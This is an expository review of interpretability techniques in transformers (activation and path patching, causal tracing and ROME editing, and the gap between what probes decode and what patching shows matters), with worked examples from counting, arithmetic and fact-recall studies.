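Ordinary patching changes an activation for every later component. If patching head A changes the answer, A may affect the output only through a later head B, or it may affect the output directly while B amplifies the effect. Patching A changes the answer in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

Path patching separates them by changing what A passes to one chosen component. Because the input to B is a sum of everything earlier components have written, the researcher can replace A's term and leave the rest alone:

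$$x_B' = x_B - a_{\text{clean}} + a_{\text{corrupted}}$$

She computes B's output from $x_B'$, inserts it into an otherwise clean run and measures the effect. Every other component still receives A's clean output, so the result reflects only the direct connection from A to B. To test A's direct effect on the answer, she makes the same replacement in the input to the final output step. If A affects the answer only through B, this replacement has no effect.

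GPT-2 small has 9,504 possible connections to test between heads in different layers, not counting those that involve MLP blocks. Researchers therefore usually start with larger units, such as the whole residual stream at one position, and then test connections only among the components that seem to matter. Gradient approximations can reduce the computation this search takes.

Even a complete list of the effects of patching each component alone may not predict what happens when two components change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains why. Suppose component A feeds component B, and the numbers *a* and *b* summarise their outputs. Patching *a* makes B recompute its output from the new value, while patching *b* leaves *a* at its clean value $a_0$. Patching one component at a time therefore never shows what happens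 when the researcher sets both values.

If B responds to A along a straight line, $b = ma + c$, the term

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero in every state that such an experiment reaches. One can add any multiple of it to a theory of how the output depends on *a* and *b*, and the theory will fit the single-component data exactly as well as before. More components make this worse. Among theories that are polynomials of degree 3 or less, two components leave 3 of 10 dimensions undetermined, while five leave 40 of 56. These results assume exactly straight-line responses, which real networks don't have. In tests on three language models, single patches were never completely blind to such interactions, but patching both components at once usually made them much easier to detect.

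Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test. Let $y(a, b)$ be the logit difference with both outputs set by the researcher, and let $a'$ and $b'$ be replacement values. They compute

$$\big[y(a', b') - y(a', b_0)\big] - \big[y(a_0, b') - y(a_0, b_0)\big]$$

which is 0 if changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In the IOI circuit, A was a head that steers attention away from the repeated name, and B was a name mover head that it feeds. The effect of a given change in B's output varied by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small changes in all eight sentence templates. This supports reusing single-head measurements for that connection, although Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, partly because comparisons with control heads were inconclusive.

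### When another component takes over

Ablation can make an important component look minor if another one compensates, as backup heads do for the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only about 0.6.

A researcher can estimate a head's direct contribution from what it writes to the residual stream and compare that with the effect of ablating it. If the ablation effect is smaller, that is a sign that another component has compensated for the head's removal. She can also ablate the head and the suspected backup head together. If performance then drops by much more than the sum of the separate drops, each head probably compensates when the other is removed. Copying the head's output from a clean run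 into a corrupted one may also reveal its role, since either head can then be enough to restore the answer.

### Values that never occur in normal use

A replacement can also have a large effect because it puts the network into a state it never learned to handle. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they compared two ways of corrupting an IOI sentence: swapping the repeated name for the other one, and adding random noise to the repeated name's input vector.

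On clean sentences, the name mover heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they behaved normally and attended to the name that was now correct. After noise was added, they split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer them brought the logit difference fully back after a swap (a score of 1.04) but less than halfway after noise (0.49). Noise also made a head that normally helps with the task appear to harm it. The noise removed the information about which name was repeated, and it also seems to have disrupted how the heads use that information. A researcher who tried only noise might have concluded that the steering heads matter less than they do.

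Swapping real names doesn't fully solve the problem, because the patched run combines activations copied from one normal run with activations from a different input, and there may be no input that produces that combination. It helps to check whether the result holds with a different replacement and whether later components still behave roughly as they do on ordinary inputs.

### Information spread over many positions

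Patching one activation at a time can also find nothing when the information is in many places. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer language model, using eight simple tasks such as writing a word in capitals, repeating it, doubling a number and giving an antonym. Each prompt contained five worked examples and then a new input, so the model had to infer the task from the examples.

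A probe identified the task from the activation at the last token of the examples with 100% accuracy in every reported layer. The researchers then averaged the activation at that token over ten prompts for one task and copied it into prompts for another task, but this did not make the model switch tasks in any of the 28 layers. Copying the activation at the first token of the new input did not make it switch either, although the probe's accuracy there reached 83%. Replacing the activation at the last example token with zeros or noise in layer 14 did not reduce the model's accuracy.

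Replacing many positions at once had a very different effect. When they copied activations from the capitals task into prompts for the repetition task at layer 8, the results over 50 tests were:

| Positions replaced | Model switched task (%) |
|---|---|
| All tokens of the examples | 96 |
| Only the answers in the examples | 94 |
| Only the inputs in the examples | 0 |

Replacing up to three answer positions had no effect, and ten produced a switch in only 10% of tests.

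This pair of tasks was unusually favourable. Across all 56 ordered pairs, the model switched in an average of 16.7% of tests. Only seven pairs reached 50%, and 40 stayed below 10%. Adding a full stop to the capitalised word prevented a switch between two versions of the same task. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the copied activations encode the format of the output, not an abstract description of the task. For the favourable pair, shuffling the copied activations among positions reduced the switch rate from 95% to 55%, so the switch did not depend entirely on their exact positions.

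The evidence that single positions fail is also more limited than the title suggests. The layer-by-layer tests covered two positions, and neither was the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes its answer. The prompts also still contained examples of the original task, so a single copied activation may have carried relevant information but been too weak to override them. The probe's perfect score may have been easy to achieve, since a probe could distinguish a capitalised word, a number and the word "positive" without any information about the task.

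Still, a search that patched only single positions would have found nothing here. A sensible next step after such a result is to patch groups of positions, then shrink the groups until the effect disappears.

### Tracing facts, and testing the result by editing

Much of the interest in patching came from causal tracing, in which Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a fact and then restored clean activations. In one example about the Space Needle, the noise reduced the model's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring MLP outputs helped most, on average, in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject, and Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLP blocks recall the fact.

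This location is approximate. Restoring one MLP block usually has little effect, so they restored several neighbouring layers together, often ten. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* points out that tracing done this way doesn't identify a single layer that holds the fact. Zhang and Nanda patched each layer of GPT-2 XL separately and added up the effects. Patching the layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as this sum, which suggests that the blocks work together and that grouping them partly causes the sharp peak. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another landmark instead of adding noise, the peak around layer 16 almost disappeared.

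Meng and colleagues used the traced location to design an editing method called ROME. It treats a weight matrix $W$ in one MLP block as a memory that maps a vector for the subject, $k$, to a vector that leads to the answer. To make the model output "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle, ROME finds a small change $\Delta$ that brings $(W + \Delta)k$ close to a vector that leads to that answer. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

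Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and then used ROME to replace each fact at several different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

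A layer's tracing effect barely predicted how well editing that layer changed a fact, which suggests that facts aren't necessarily easiest to change where tracing locates them. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. Knowing which layer was edited explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

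One reason for caution about these figures is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But that can't fully explain tracing's small contribution. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing set-ups and asked the model to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. The choice of layer then explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average across all the tests, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing.

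In their view, tracing shows where a representation carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override that information, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. A change in one layer may override what many other layers contribute. They also note that tracing helped identify the last subject token as a good position to edit. Its average results may therefore be useful even though it doesn't predict the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

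More recent work fits that distinction fairly well. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that a single well-chosen layer works nearly as well for most facts as choosing the best layer for each one. The best layer depends much more on the model than on the facts. On the hardest of their datasets for GPT-2 XL, choosing the best layer for each fact gave a rewrite accuracy of 0.89, the best single layer gave 0.83, and the layer chosen by tracing gave 0.69. A gradient-based method usually chose better layers than tracing, but tracing was better than choosing at random.

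Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same location by tracing models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The best layers to edit overlapped with that location but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

Two studies of models that process more than text found more support for tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), 95.2% of edits succeeded at layers chosen by tracing, compared with 94.8% at the last three layers. The advantage was larger on a stricter test of whether edits generalise (75.0% against 70.9%), but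 the traced layers did worse on a strict test of whether unrelated knowledge stays intact (17.4% against 19.8%). Neither comparison shows that tracing can choose the best layer for an individual fact.

The traced layer may vary even for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 14 and 18. These are only a few examples, but they make it hard to interpret a claim that a fact is in a particular layer.

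Edits are also a flawed standard for judging tracing, because they can make the traced components look special when others would work just as well. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied 16 attention heads that probes had linked to truthful answers in a model with 1,024 heads. A standard edit to these heads made answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often did almost nothing. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked just as well as the original 16, and both came close to the effect of training the whole model.

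They then repeated the test on single heads. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, five could each produce the full effect alone, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If edits can succeed in so many places, ROME's success at the traced layers is not strong evidence that the facts are stored there. Likewise, the fact that tracing doesn't predict the best edits is not strong evidence that they are stored somewhere else.

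## Where decoding and patching disagree

Probing and patching can give opposite results for the same activation. Huang and Chang applied both to their counting network. Patching some activations changed the network's answer, even though probes recovered the count from them poorly. Patching others had no effect, although probes recovered the count from them with over 90% accuracy.

The network is ViT-B/32, a standard vision transformer. Huang and Chang took a version already trained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on 750 of their 1,000 shape images, keeping the other 250 for testing.

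### Six patches and three probes

Call the square A and the rectangle B. The clean image contains both, and the corrupted image contains only A. Huang and Chang copied activations in each direction, one layer at a time:

| Activation copied | Copied from | Copied into | Change in answer | Layers where this works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's patches | Two-shape run | One-shape run | 1 to 2 | Early |
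| The empty patches where B was | One-shape run | Two-shape run | 2 to 1 | Early |
| A's patch | Two-shape run | One-shape run | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| A's patch | One-shape run | Two-shape run | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS token | Two-shape run | One-shape run | 1 to 2 | Final |
| CLS token | One-shape run | Two-shape run | 2 to 1 | Final |

The results for B are unsurprising because, early in the network, each token mostly represents its own image patch. Copying B's activations is therefore much like drawing the rectangle into the other image.

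More surprisingly, copying A's token from one run to the other in the middle layers changes the answer, even though this doesn't add or remove a shape. A is the same square in the same place in both images, so its token starts out identical in the two runs. The information that changes the answer must therefore have reached it from the rest of the image through attention.

For the probes, Huang and Chang took the CLS token, one random object token and one random background token from each image, and trained linear classifiers to choose among the ten counts. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the early layers, accuracy was low for all three kinds of token. In the middle layers, accuracy on the CLS token rose sharply to above 90%. Accuracy on object tokens climbed slowly and passed 90% only in the final layers, where patching them no longer changed the answer. The count could be decoded from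 the CLS token from the middle layers onwards, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

### Three and four shapes

With more shapes, patching object tokens in the middle layers moved the answer towards the clean count, but often not all the way. The layers are numbered 0 to 11.

| Clean image | Corrupted image | Shapes copied from the clean run | Best answer | Layers |
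|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle and 2 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2 of 3 | 7–8 |
| Rectangle and 2 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and 1 square | 2 of 3 | Not given |
| Rectangle and 2 squares | 2 squares | Both squares | 3 of 3 | 6–9 |
| Rectangle and 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2 of 4 | 6–8 |
| Rectangle and 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and 1 square | 3 of 4 | 6–7 |
| Rectangle and 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and 2 squares | Below 4 | Not given |

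Patching restored the full count only when the corrupted image was missing just one shape. Copying the rectangle's tokens from the four-shape image produced the answer "2", which doesn't fit either simple account of what those tokens hold. If they held an exact total, the answer should have been "4". If they recorded only that a rectangle was present, copying them should have changed nothing, because the corrupted image already had a rectangle.

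Huang and Chang take this as further evidence, alongside the probes, that object tokens in the middle layers contain only inaccurate information about the count. They may be right, but in every failed case the copied set left out at least one square. The background tokens and the CLS token also kept their values from the one-shape image, which may have lowered the answer. Copying every shape at once would have been a fairer test.

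### How deep the mismatch goes

Whether an activation counts as "causal but not decodable" depends on which variable the probe is trained to decode, which helps explain parts of this mismatch. In the early layers, B's tokens change the answer even though the count cannot be decoded from them. To do this, they only need to encode that a shape is present, and a probe trained to detect black patches would surely succeed on them.

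In the middle layers, the probe's task is harder than the patching test. The main patching experiments test whether a token can change the answer from 1 to 2, while the probe has to pick the exact count out of ten. A token that encodes only a rough count could therefore change the answer when patched, even if the probe can't read the exact count from it. Training a probe to tell one-shape from two-shape images, using the same token and layer as the patch, would be more informative. The probes also had only 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, since equally large probes did well on later layers.

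Part of the result for the final layers follows from the architecture. The network computes its answer from the CLS token alone, so changing an object token after the last layer cannot affect the answer. The result is informative only for earlier layers. In the four-shape example, copying the rectangle had stopped working by layer 9, even though the CLS token could still have read from it in two further layers.

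The CLS result has a different complication. When Huang and Chang patched the CLS token in a middle layer, every other token kept its value from the original image, so later attention could restore the original count. The network may well use the count in the middle-layer CLS token during an ordinary run but also have enough information elsewhere to override a patched value.

### Testing the proposed explanation

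Huang and Chang suggest that attention carries the count from object tokens to the CLS token during the middle layers. Object tokens would then matter until this transfer is complete, and the CLS token would matter afterwards. This explanation, which they call preliminary, fits the patching results, but they did not test it by blocking attention.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict the closing brackets in sequences such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of how many brackets were open had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number, yet removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention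 from the closing position to the matching bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

In further experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the directions the probes found help determine where the second layer attends, so even in this case the model does not entirely ignore them.

The equivalent test in the counting network would be to block the CLS token's attention to object tokens, a few layers at a time. If the explanation is right, this should disrupt the count when done in the middle layers but not in the last few.

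The explanation also leaves open why object tokens become so readable at the end. They might build up the count by exchanging information with one another, or they might copy it from the CLS token after the network already has the answer. The CLS token becomes readable first, which fits the second possibility, but evidence from other vision transformers is mixed.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, studied a ViT-B/32 that classifies photographs. They applied its final classification layer to the patch tokens, and the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of them. Cutting attention between patches reduced this share to 0.12%, but cutting attention between the patches and the CLS token left it unchanged, so the correct class can be decoded from patches in this network without information from the CLS token.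 They also found that linear-probe scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the network's decision.

Evidence for the other route comes from a larger network, DINOv2-L, which learned from images without labels. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) examined the network's background patches that receive more attention from the CLS token than any patch of the main object does. These patches first attended strongly to the CLS token, with an average weight of 0.40 at layer 15. Their vectors became unusually long and attracted the CLS token's attention only later. When the researchers stopped all patches from attending to the CLS token, the average length of these vectors fell from 523 to 124, and the attention they received fell by about 60%.

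So patches can receive global information from the CLS token, but these measurements do not show how much of it a probe could read. To find out which route the counting network uses, one could cut its patches off from the CLS token and probe the late object tokens again.

The CLS token also doesn't always become informative first. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained to match images with captions, ordinary patches reveal an image's class better than the CLS token does, and that the CLS token overtakes them near the end. Image tokens may stop affecting the output in the late layers of other models too. *Getting to the Point* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a vision-language model fine-tuned to count, replacing the image tokens' activations in earlier layers changes the model's answer, but replacing them in the last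 layers hardly ever does.

All of Huang and Chang's results come from one saved version of one network, and the patching results come from 20 pairs of images. The shapes in their images fill whole patches. Real objects cross patch borders and share patches with other things, which would make it much harder to copy exactly one object. Their probes are linear and read one token at a time, so they would miss a count spread over several tokens. The mismatch between decoding and patching looks real for this network, but there is little reason to expect the same layers or the same cause in another.

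### Readable steps that the answer does not use

The counting study has no agreed list of steps that the network ought to go through. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task that has one. The model receives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, and must output the digit at that position when *N* is written in base *B*:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

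When *N* = 255 and *B* = 16, both digits are 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. For *D* = 1, the formula divides 255 by 16 to get about 15.94, rounds down to 15, and takes the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 15. For *D* = 2, 255 / 256 rounds down to 0, so the right output is "00".

A network could first compute $B^D$, then the quotient $N/B^D$, then the rounded quotient and finally the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from scratch. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of *N* and *B* that were not in the training data.

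Probes seemed to find the steps of the computation. *D* comes last in the test prompts, so the activations at its token can also carry information about *N* and *B*. From that token, a linear probe recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 at layer 0 and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96 at layer 2. The final answer was most readable at the output positions in the last layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. A regression on the raw values of *N*, *B* and *D* reached an $R^2$ of only 0.50 for the quotient, so a simple relationship with the inputs does not fully explain the probe's result.

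Results from an untrained network weaken this evidence considerably. Even with random weights, the *D* token made the intermediate values substantially decodable, in some cases almost as decodable as after training. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one, compared with 89% for the final answer at the output positions.

Darade and Thorat then blocked the output positions from attending to the *D* token. Accuracy was still 91% with layers 2 to 9 blocked, but fell to 35% when they blocked layer 1 as well. The output positions therefore rely heavily on information they get from *D* in the early layers. That information could still be the quotient, which probes could already decode in those layers.

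Darade and Thorat used a narrow form of patching to find out what the outputs were reading. A token's "key" helps determine how much a head attends to it, and its "value" is what the head passes on. In every layer, the researchers replaced the *D* token's keys and values with those from another prompt, called the donor, but only where the output positions read them. They left everything else unchanged. Each donor differed from the original prompt in one of the three inputs and had a different correct answer.

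When the donor differed only in *N* or only in *B*, the model's answer never changed. When it differed only in *D*, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. If the outputs relied on the quotient from this token, a donor with a different *N* should have changed some answers. The result for *D* shows that the replacement can change the answer, which makes the null results for *N* and *B* much more convincing than they would be alone.

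Replacing the keys and values in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in an average of 68% of cases across the three networks (range 43% to 81%). No single layer carries all the information about *D*.

The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. *N*, *B* and *D* seem to reach the output positions mostly by separate routes, and the network may compute the quotient at those positions, but Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there. They offer a possible explanation for an unused quotient at the *D* token. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every position, so an operation that is useful for the output may also run where nothing depends on its result.

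### The gap in pretrained language models

Small networks trained for one task might be a special case. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in a pretrained model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They analysed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as the model judged factual statements true or false after being instructed to answer deceptively. The probe is a single direction in the layer-20 activations. Given one true and one false statement, it scores the true one higher about 98% of the time.

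The researchers split the probe's direction $w$ using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. The probe's weight on feature *i* is $w^\top d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. They ranked the features by the size of this weight, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

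They then removed 16 features at a time and measured how often the model's answer flipped and how far the probe's own score moved:

| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and activity together | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Largest probe weights | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Greatest effect on the model's preference, by gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
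| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. The probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features matter, because a feature can have a large weight but rarely be active. Features chosen to reproduce the probe's actual scores, which also depend on activity, changed almost as many answers as the whole direction. In this case, good evidence about decoding was also good evidence about causes, which somewhat weakens the claim in the paper's title.

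The flips did not make the model more honest. In one test on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These shared features also had a smaller advantage on statements that were not used to choose them. Removing them flipped 12.2% of those answers, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe ranked highly.

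Another probe's most important features depended heavily on how it was trained. Tiwari and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe with penalties of different strengths on large weights, and its training accuracy was always at least 98%. But when they compared the 30 most important features under the strongest penalty with the 30 under no penalty, only 7% of the features in either list were in both (a Jaccard overlap of 0.07). All of these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

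Sakata and colleagues decoded what a concept belongs to and then tried to change it, and the gap between decoding and editing success varied a great deal between models and subjects. For people's occupations, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.92 for decoding and 0.69 for editing, while Qwen3 14B scored 0.85 and 0.25. For research topics, edits succeeded less than 20% of the time in every model, although decoding accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.69.

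Decoding also transferred between subjects better than editing did. When the researchers fitted their method to one subject and applied it to another, decoding accuracy often stayed fairly high, but edits worked much less well, and for some pairs of subjects almost never. Using one shared mapping for all subjects in Llama 3.1 8B reduced decoding accuracy from 0.75 to 0.66 and the success rate of edits from 0.56 to 0.36. Some of what makes a concept decodable seems to be common to many subjects, whereas the directions that change answers are more specific to each subject.

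Successful edits could also change relations the researchers had not targeted. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should also place it in Western Europe and Europe. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the new country was in the same region, the model kept the correct region and continent 85% of the time. The edited directions may therefore convey a rough location more reliably than a particular country.

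A failed edit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the edit has to make a false answer more likely than the answer the model has already learned.

The reverse mismatch also appears in larger models. In the clearest example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B that separates image activations from text activations. Removing it while the model read only text affected reasoning about coloured objects, relative to a logic task, more than removing any of 100 random directions did. Yet a probe limited to this direction could tell navigation problems from Boolean ones with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. This is less striking than it sounds, because a direction that separates images from text had little reason to separate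 two kinds of text. Removing it also had almost no effect on navigation, so the probe and the intervention were testing different things. In Chameleon-7B the readable direction was also causal, while in BAGEL one readable direction was not.

### Reading the four combinations

Even when probing and ablation agree, an activation may not carry the variable being studied. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested attention heads that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Probes could decode task information from these heads, and restoring one head's activations after ablation repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. In a control where both prompts called for the same operation, the copied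 activation produced a rise of 1.34. The head therefore seems to carry something broader about the prompt than the instruction to add.

A result from either method can also have several causes. The possible interpretations below are for one activation and one variable, such as the number of shapes, and draw partly on Barez and colleagues.

| Can a probe read it? | Does patching change the answer? | Example | What it may mean |
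|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | CLS token in the final layers of the counting network | Later computation uses the variable, or the patch also moves other information that changes the answer. |
| Yes | No | Object tokens in the final layers; the quotient at the *D* token | The information is left over or copied from elsewhere, other activations make up for the change, or the probe computes the variable itself. |
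| No | Yes | Object tokens in the middle layers | The variable is present in a rough or nonlinear form, the activation carries something else that affects the answer, or the patch disrupts the network. |
| No | No | CLS token in the early layers | The variable has not arrived, it is spread over many activations, or both tests are too weak to detect it. |

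## Counting in language models and vision-language models

The counting vision transformer learned a single task from images of one kind. Researchers can also ask a pretrained language model to count the words in a list, or a vision-language model to count the items in an image. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder first turns the image into vectors, and its patches can attend to one another in any direction. The language model that processes these vectors lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last item in a list is the first whose activation could reflect the whole count.

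### Moving a count into another prompt

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found that the logit lens and the tuned lens gave unreliable readings of numbers, so they built CountScope, a version of Patchscopes for counting. It uses a small prompt that contains a placeholder item and asks how many items there are. The researcher copies an activation, for example from the fifth "apple" in a longer list, into the placeholder and records the probability of each number. As in Patchscopes, later layers may compute part of the count themselves, but they have little to count because the activation comes from only one "apple".

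For experiments that swap activations between prompts, they define a causal influence score. Let $C'$ be a prompt before the patch and $C^*$ the same prompt after it. Let $r'$ be the original answer and $\tilde r$ the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the patch:

$$\text{CI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(P(\tilde r \mid C^*) - P(\tilde r \mid C')\big) + \big(P(r' \mid C') - P(r' \mid C^*)\big)\Big]$$

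Suppose a patch raises the probability of the predicted answer from 0 to 0.82 and lowers that of the original answer from 1 to 0. The score is then (0.82 + 1) / 2 = 0.91. A patch that changes nothing scores 0. A patch that lowers the original answer's probability from 1 to 0 without making the predicted answer more likely scores 0.5, so an intermediate score is hard to interpret without the separate probabilities.

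The main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B for text and Qwen2.5-VL 7B for images, with one to nine items and the question after the list or image:

| Test | Part changed | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability of the right number after zeroing | List or image | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Same | Question | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Causal influence after swapping with another prompt | List or image | 0.61 | 0.57 |
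| Same | Question | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The information that determines the answer is therefore mostly in the activations of the list or image, even though the model processes these before the question.

The final item in a list matters most, and zeroing it alone lowered the probability of the right number by 0.95 on average. Hasani and colleagues swapped final items between lists of different lengths and found that the model does not just copy its answer from the final item. An item from a longer list usually moved the answer towards that list's length, but an item from a shorter list moved it towards the original length minus one. They propose that the model outputs the largest number stored anywhere in the list. If the last item of a seven-item list is replaced with one from a three-item list, the sixth item still stores a 6, so the answer should be 6. This account fits much better when the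 question comes first. For one swapped item, the scores were 0.54 with a longer source list and 0.25 with a shorter one, compared with 0.11 and 0.05 when the question came last.

### A counter that carries on from a copied item

CountScope can usually decode an item's position in the list from its activation. When the items were all the same word, the probability of decoding the correct position was about 1.00 for each of the first five items and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. In lists of different words, it fell to 0.57 for the fifth item and 0.12 for the ninth. Decoding from the commas was more reliable in these lists, although from the second comma onwards the result was usually the number of the next item (for example, 4 for the comma after the third item).

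These numbers could be labels that the model attaches to each position, or they could be states of a counter that the model updates from one item to the next. Hasani and colleagues tested this by copying the last *k* items of one list over the first *k* items of another and letting the model continue from there. Suppose the source list has five items, the target has four, and *k* is 2. The copied items carry 4 and 5. If the model labels positions, the next two items should carry 3 and 4. If it updates a counter, they should carry 6 and 7, and the answer should be

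$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k = 5 + 4 - 2 = 7$$

The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* gives the probabilities behind the scores. For Qwen2.5 with the question first, they are:

| Items copied | Probability of the answer a counter predicts | Probability of the original answer | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
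| 2 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The result for two items is strong evidence for a counter. The score for one item is not evidence for a counter, because it comes entirely from the loss of the original answer. The score for three items probably understates the effect. The two probabilities in that row add up to more than 1, so the predicted and original answers must sometimes have been the same. This happens whenever the source list has exactly three items, and the patch then has nothing to change.

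Llama 3 showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.33, 0.78 and 0.67. When the question came after the list, however, neither model scored above 0.25. These models may therefore continue counting from a copied value mainly when they have already processed an instruction to count. The vision-language models scored between 0.22 and 0.59, and their scores differed less between the two prompt orders.

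The counter can also restart. When a list groups its items by type, the model tends to keep a separate count for each group. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the count at the last apple is 4, not 6. If only one other item separates the apples, the count continues.

### Counts in the background of an image

In images with five shapes, CountScope decoded a similar sequence, but much less clearly. The correct position had a probability of 0.51 for the first shape and 0.76 for the fifth, and CountScope decoded "5" more often than "4" from the fourth shape. The region around the last shape most often carried the total. Hasani and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder causes this difference from text, because it can combine information from the whole image before the language model starts.

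Much of the count was in patches that contain no shape at all. They copied either the background patches or the shape patches into CountScope and measured the probability of the right number:

| Image size in patches | Shape patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

These probabilities need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of a fixed amount of information. Background patches alone are enough to produce the right number more often as the image gets larger. This may be because larger images have more background patches. Five shapes that each fill one patch leave 4 background patches in the smallest image and 95 in the largest. Copying equal numbers of patches from each group would test this explanation.

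### From the image to the answer

CountScope shows what an activation can make the model output in another prompt. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead asked which tokens determine the answer to the original prompt. They made 100 pairs of images of black dots, keeping the layout the same and changing only the number of dots, for example from three to five. They copied the activations of one group of tokens at a time from one image's run to the other's, layer by layer, and measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched to the other image's count.

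Before about layer 15 of 28, copying all the image tokens usually switched the answer. From layer 15 onwards this effect fell sharply, while the effect of copying the last prompt token rose to a peak at layer 23. Copying the question or the system prompt had almost no effect at any layer. The drop after layer 15 shows that the later layers no longer depend much on the image tokens for the count. This is more informative than the early effect, which is unsurprising, as it was in the counting vision transformer.

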